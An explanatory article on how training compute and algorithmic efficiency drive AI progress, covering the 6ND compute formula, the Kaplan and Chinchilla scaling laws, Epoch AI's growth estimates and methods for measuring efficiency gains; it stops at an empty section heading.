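# Training compute and algorithmic efficiency as drivers of AI progress

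## What do training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute mean?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. Developers have used far more compute to train each new generation of models, and better methods and data have let them get more capability from each unit of compute. Researchers often multiply training compute and algorithmic efficiency into a single quantity, effective compute, which expresses an improvement in methods as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect.

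Forecasters want to separate training compute from algorithmic efficiency because the two have different limits. More training compute takes chips, electricity and money, while more efficiency takes research and better data. If spending on compute stalled, the outlook would depend on how much past progress had come from efficiency. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and researchers developed the definitions for these models.

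### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to give the token that came next a higher probability, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

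The cost depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the count that became standard. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so running a model costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the first pass, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for a whole training run:

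C ≈ 6ND

For example, Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take almost 19 years to do this. Running the model takes about 140 billion FLOP per token. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so any model has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before running it has taken as much compute as training it.

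The approximation is close. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. The short formula omits the computation that relates each token to those before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a model of Chinchilla's dimensions, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula implies that this extra computation equals the whole 2N at around 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so for them N counts only the parameters in use.

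Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Post-training covers all later training that shapes the model for use, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed post-training techniques and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. Developers have since put much more weight on training models to reason at length before they answer. The compute this takes is hard to estimate, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, finds too few public figures on post-training to calculate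 a growth rate. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run, not the experiments that led up to it.

### From compute to loss

Researchers judge pre-training by the loss. This is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

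A scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts the loss from N, D and C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of each of the three, provided the other two are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplies the loss by about 0.95. They also concluded that developers should use a growing compute budget mainly for a bigger model rather than more data. In their fit, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens.

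Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, showed that these models were too big for their budgets. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and modelled the final loss as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. No amount of compute removes it. The second term, A/N^α, is the loss added by using a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger N means a smaller D, so reducing one term increases the other. The developer gets the best model at the balance where a small shift in either direction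 would no longer lower the total loss.

Their three methods of estimating that point gave similar answers. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' work. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion, each about as the square root of compute. At Chinchilla's scale, the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter.

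The earlier study got this wrong partly because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and the final result is best if the decrease ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took some losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. As a result, small budgets seemed to need more data than they do, and the need for data seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Their models were also much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters.

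Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Other changes may explain part of the higher score. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and the team's smaller experiments show that these changes helped. The team also compared only this one pair of models at large scale. However, in a separate comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, also beat one with 4.7 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

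One of the three estimates did contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the equation again. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with their other two methods and with the 20 they had used for Chinchilla itself. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow: to earn them, the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs. The cause was mundane. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points when it should have summed them, and as a result it stopped early, which the original team has confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text made the printed equation worse still. The new fit is:

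L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected estimate is about 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthened the main finding. Schaeffer and colleagues have since found the result robust to sizable perturbations, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But the ratio of 20 is best only for the training compute budget, so developers who expect heavy use train smaller models for longer. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

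With Chinchilla's N and D, the re-estimated equation gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974 nats. The last two terms, the penalties for size and data, are almost equal. For Gopher they are 0.050 for size and 0.132 for data, which reflects its undertraining. If Chinchilla's compute increases tenfold and the increase is split evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Two more tenfold increases, split the same way, bring the total to 1,000 times the original compute.

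| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss (nats) | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Every tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so the absolute gain shrinks each time. All four rows lie beyond the 16-billion-parameter models used in the fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature at the upper end of their data, so the lower rows are an illustration, not a forecast. The constants are also uncertain. E has a standard error of 0.03, although it cancels out in the difference between any two rows.

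A fall of 0.05 nats can matter, because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in what a model can do. By the same equation, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. This is a reason to measure capability directly.

### From loss to capability

Researchers usually measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A benchmark that separates today's models tends to become useless within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right, so it can't be used to compare models released many years apart. Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. It uses the results of models that have taken several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark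 is.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty and one for slope. The expected score is an S-shaped function of slope × (capability − difficulty). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the curve flattens far above or below that point. A computer program finds the numbers that best fit all the observed scores. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date or training compute, so the results can be used to study how capability depends on either.

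The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier edition of the index, the first version of GPT-4 scored about 126. It solved 92 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1 percent of a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 solved 87 percent of the mock AIME.

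Ho and colleagues concede that no single number fully captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which inflates both its test scores and its index score.

### A curve that shifts to the left

Epoch AI defines progress in AI software using a graph of capability against training compute, with compute marked in factors of ten. A developer who trains the same kind of model with more compute moves up along a rising line. A better method, such as stricter filtering of the training text, shifts the line to the left, so that each level of capability takes less compute than before. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is called catch-up progress. The same shift also means that a developer who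 keeps using the same amount of compute gets a more capable model.

The horizontal distance between the old line and the new one is the compute-equivalent gain. In the procedure Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers train a model as well as possible with compute C, measure its performance, and measure again with the improvement in place. They then estimate C′, the compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score. The gain is C′/C, so an improvement with a gain of 5 helps as much as five times the training compute would.

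One of their cases is Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain is therefore above 20, but its exact size is unknown because nobody trained the model that would have tied with Toolformer. The gain also applies only to those tests. InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training models on human examples and preferences, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Extra pre-training compute tends to help more evenly across tasks, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark is usually less useful overall than five times the pre-training compute.

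The scaling law gives the same quantity for loss. With the re-estimated constants, the loss above E shrinks as C^−0.178 when N and D grow in the best proportion. A method that cuts the loss above E by 10 percent therefore has the same effect as using about 1.8 times the compute, and one that cuts it by a third has the same effect as using nearly ten times the compute. These factors are large because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so it takes a lot more compute to match even a modest improvement made by other means.

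Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date or method, so a figure is meaningful only if the reference is stated. For example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP using methods five times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

All this assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one, so that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. If a method instead changed the exponent in the last calculation, making the line steeper, its gain would grow as compute increased. Such a scale-dependent improvement has no single efficiency factor, and effective compute then depends on the size of the training run used to measure it.

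The word "algorithmic" is also misleading, because most estimates of algorithmic efficiency count anything that reduces the compute needed, including better training data. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an extreme case. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, so a developer without a stronger model to copy from could not have achieved the same result with so little compute.

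### Rates of change

Writers on the subject give growth rates as a factor per year, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year.

| Factor per year | Doubling (or halving) time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 0.30 |
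| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.78 |

The same figures can describe how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, that compute halves about every 7.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a halving time of approximately eight months for language models since 2012, equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 5 in the table is the factor by which training compute for frontier language models grows each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Frontier models are those among the most capable at their release.

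The yearly growth factor of effective compute is the growth factor of training compute multiplied by that of algorithmic efficiency. Adding their orders of magnitude gives the same result, but adding their doubling times does not. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this arithmetic to the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training them took 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively, an increase of roughly 10,000 times. Efficiency gains of 3 times a year over four years multiply that by about 80, so effective compute rose about 800,000 times. The efficiency factor is very sensitive to the yearly rate, and at 10 times a year it would be 10,000, as large as the growth in compute itself.

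## How fast has training compute grown, and where did the growth come from?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Developers achieved this by using more chips, running them for longer and switching to faster ones. The leading companies no longer disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders infer most of the figures from indirect evidence.

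### Estimating compute from the outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three methods for estimating training compute. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the researchers use the 6ND formula and multiply the result by the number of passes through the data if there was more than one. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The researchers prefer this method because it requires the fewest assumptions.

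Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation in large runs is usually 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30 percent utilisation the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

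As a last resort, researchers infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Epoch AI tested this by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Researchers also can't use these estimates to study how capability depends on compute, because the method already assumes that relationship.

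Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each with 90 percent confidence. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the loosest grade, because that estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch also counts a 16-bit operation the same as a more precise 32-bit one. Chips perform low-precision operations faster, so some of the growth in FLOP comes from developers switching to lower precision.

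| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Reported chips and run length |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
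| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Company statements on chips and run length |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to running 100,000 of them for just over 100 days. It based this estimate on what it knew about Grok 3 and on xAI's statements about how much the company had scaled up. Epoch AI warns that the figure is very uncertain because these statements are often vague.

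### Four times a year or five?

The growth rate depends on which models are counted. In its main study of the trend, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. A model is notable if, for instance, its paper has more than 1,000 citations or a product with many users relies on it. Many notable models therefore used far less compute than the largest models of their time. The 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year for notable models.

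Training compute for the ten largest language models at any given time grew 5.0-fold a year after mid-2020, with a much wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Compute for notable language models as a whole had grown even faster, 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, because it started so low. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, described a model that took only about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around the time of GPT-3, and their compute then grew at roughly the same pace as that of the other systems.

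Growth in training compute for the ten largest AI models of any kind had already slowed, to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Epoch AI suggests that researchers had until then been running experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could expand quickly once they saw that bigger models worked, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. The growth rate also depends on which models are counted, and including two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

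Over five years, growth of 4.1-fold a year increases compute about 1,160 times, while growth of 5-fold a year increases it about 3,130 times. The landmark models fall between these two rates. If compute had grown 4-fold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and at 5-fold a year it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,700 times in a little over five years, or 4.3-fold a year.

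These series select models by training compute rather than capability, and the largest models weren't always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. The 5-fold rate therefore measures how fast the biggest training runs grew, and much of the improvement in the best models came from sources other than increased training compute.

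### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts, looking at the ten largest models at any given time. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the shares are calculated from the logarithms of the yearly growth factors.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
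| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for these models. If we count only the models for which Epoch AI has all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation also seems to have improved, by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had data on it and Epoch AI left it out.

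The number of chips matters more for the five largest models, where it accounts for about 48 percent of the growth. More chips also cost more, and Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

### Why a run shouldn't last much longer than nine months

Run length is the only source of growth whose limit doesn't depend on money or supply. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it appeared. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months waste effort, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods.

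Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting a month earlier adds a month of training, but the developer has to commit to chips and methods that are a month older. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, a run of d years ends with effective compute proportional to:

d × e^(−gd)

This is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year and that the computation chips deliver per dollar grows 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. By the same formula, an 18-month run would end with about 30 percent less effective compute than an 8.6-month run that finished on the same day.

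The limit depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the best run length under the formula would be 4.6 months. Epoch AI's own interval, which allows for progress of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit also holds only if a developer can't upgrade much during a run. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the calculation because it thinks companies can, with some engineering work, add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

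If run length keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, it will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029, and growth from longer runs would then stop. Epoch AI says that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. With the newer figures, 1.4-fold out of a total of 5-fold, the share is closer to a fifth. Without that contribution, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, or around 580-fold over five years, compared with 3,130-fold at the 5-fold rate.

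Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, if power, supply and money allow, or by spreading a training run over several clusters. OpenAI has already used several clusters for one run. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5.

### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute

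Before GPT-5, each of OpenAI's numbered models used about 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

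Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by up to a factor of about nine. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, from benchmark scores. The blogger tmychow says in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5's pre-training took ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates 100 to 200 times the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train two recent Chinese models, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

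An analysis by tmychow suggests that GPT-4.5 was not a failure of scaling. He used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute when methods barely change. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that relationship predicted. But Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

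Developers could instead put more compute into post-training. Until recently, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training much more effective. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. The estimate is based on limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

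This explains why OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but in principle it could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and got an even better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. New post-training methods need many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a larger model because the model has to work through large numbers of practice tasks. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks and data. With Anthropic ahead in coding and the public waiting for GPT-5, OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

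OpenAI was using more compute overall. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's training compute doesn't include the compute used in the experiments that made the model possible.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep delivering gains for little extra compute. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training 10-fold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of pre-training's compute matches it within eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute means at least doubling the total. Epoch AI expected post-training to grow this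 fast for not much more than a year, after which developers would go back to scaling up the whole training run. It noted that a shortage of good pre-training data or of practice tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

Grok 4 is the best-known model near that point. When xAI launched it, the company suggested that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Outside analysts disagree over whether this meant FLOP or chip time. In reinforcement learning, the model generates long answers one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If xAI meant chip time, reinforcement learning may have taken only a fifth as many FLOP as pre-training, which would be a sixth of the total.

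Public evidence about 2026 models is vaguer. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training but that more compute for initial training still helps. OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

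### What can be said about 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a test of Epoch AI's prediction. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI) in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation.

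Total compute depends on how long the chips ran as well as how many there were, but the prediction only requires more compute than GPT-4.5 used. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about five weeks. The prediction has very probably come true, though the evidence is OpenAI's own account and a rough calculation.

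The rate of 5-fold a year describes growth up to about the middle of 2025, and a speed-up or slowdown since then could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, none from 2026, and its summary of findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Only nine of the 33 have what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate, including Inflection-2, the only model whose developer reported the total directly. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure at all.

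*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), by Vladimir Nesov, informally estimates that pre-training the largest models of 2026 takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These models probably include Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and may include OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nesov gave the arithmetic in a discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*. In late 2025 each leading company had data centres drawing 1 to 2 gigawatts. A training run might get 300 megawatts of that, enough for about 200,000 H100s, which can together perform 4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Three months at 40 percent utilisation comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

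This is an estimate of what a company could have done with its hardware, and none of the companies has confirmed it. Other participants in the discussion disputed Nesov's assumptions about model size, which matter because a small model can't make good use of so much pre-training. One cited a presentation by Huang that featured a GPT model with 2 trillion parameters, well below the 6 to 7 trillion Nesov had suggested for OpenAI's next model.

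If Nesov is right, the largest runs have kept growing, but at a rate towards the slow end of Epoch AI's range. Six years of growth from GPT-3 would lead to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 4-fold a year and 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 5-fold. However, his figure leaves out reinforcement learning. If that took as much compute as pre-training, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about midway between the two projections on a logarithmic scale.

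## How can the effect of better algorithms be separated from the effect of more compute?

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a single model, but algorithmic efficiency can only be measured by comparing models, and the models worth comparing usually differ in both compute and methods. A language model from 2023 used better techniques than one from 2018, but its developer probably also used far more compute to train it. Most researchers have tried to separate the two effects using records of existing models. They either choose a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time, or fit an equation in which performance depends on both compute and the date.

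### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed result

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 outperformed every earlier system on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they retrained AlexNet, its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1 percent of the test images. They then trained open-source versions of later models and recorded how much compute each used to reach that score.

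| Model | Year | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years. Hernandez and Brown express this as a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have improved hardware 11-fold over the same period. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these figures to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

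This method trains every model to the same score, so it needs no equation to convert a better score into compute. But the result depends on training details and on the task. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, many of the later models reached AlexNet's accuracy with two to four times less compute. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30-fold. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years.

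Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold is probably an underestimate of progress in image recognition, because their method measures progress only after a capability first exists. No earlier system had matched AlexNet. Scaling one up until it did might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the method doesn't count the compute that AlexNet's invention avoided.

The estimated halving time can also depend on the performance level chosen. Hernandez and Brown tried one other level, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50, and found a similar halving time of 17 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found much larger differences, using how often a model's first guess was right as its measure of accuracy. It estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, 5.4 months for 84 percent and 0.67 months for 88 percent. The last figure would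 mean that methods improved about 250,000-fold a year. Older methods may need almost unlimited compute to get close to the current record, so a demanding threshold makes nearly all progress look algorithmic. The other thresholds give broadly similar estimates, though.

### Putting the date into the equation

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one equation to the published results of well over 100 image classifiers. In their equation, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped functions, one of effective compute and one of effective data. The term for effective compute is:

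constant + a × (year − 2012) + b × ln(compute)

Here b is the benefit of multiplying compute by e, about 2.7, and a is the benefit of using methods that are one year newer. One year of progress in methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(a/b). Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a at 0.159 and b at 0.154, so a year of progress is worth as much as 2.8 times the compute, and the compute needed for the same performance halves about every 8 months. When they repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, the average halving time was 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

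That is almost twice as fast as the rate Hernandez and Brown found. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference: AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold by later standards, and Hernandez and Brown ran old models on modern software, which may have hidden some of the progress.

The estimate depends on the ratio a/b, so an error in b matters as much as an error in a. If the fit underestimates b, the effect of compute, by half, then a/b doubles, and a true improvement of 2.8-fold a year looks like nearly 8-fold.

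### The equation for language models

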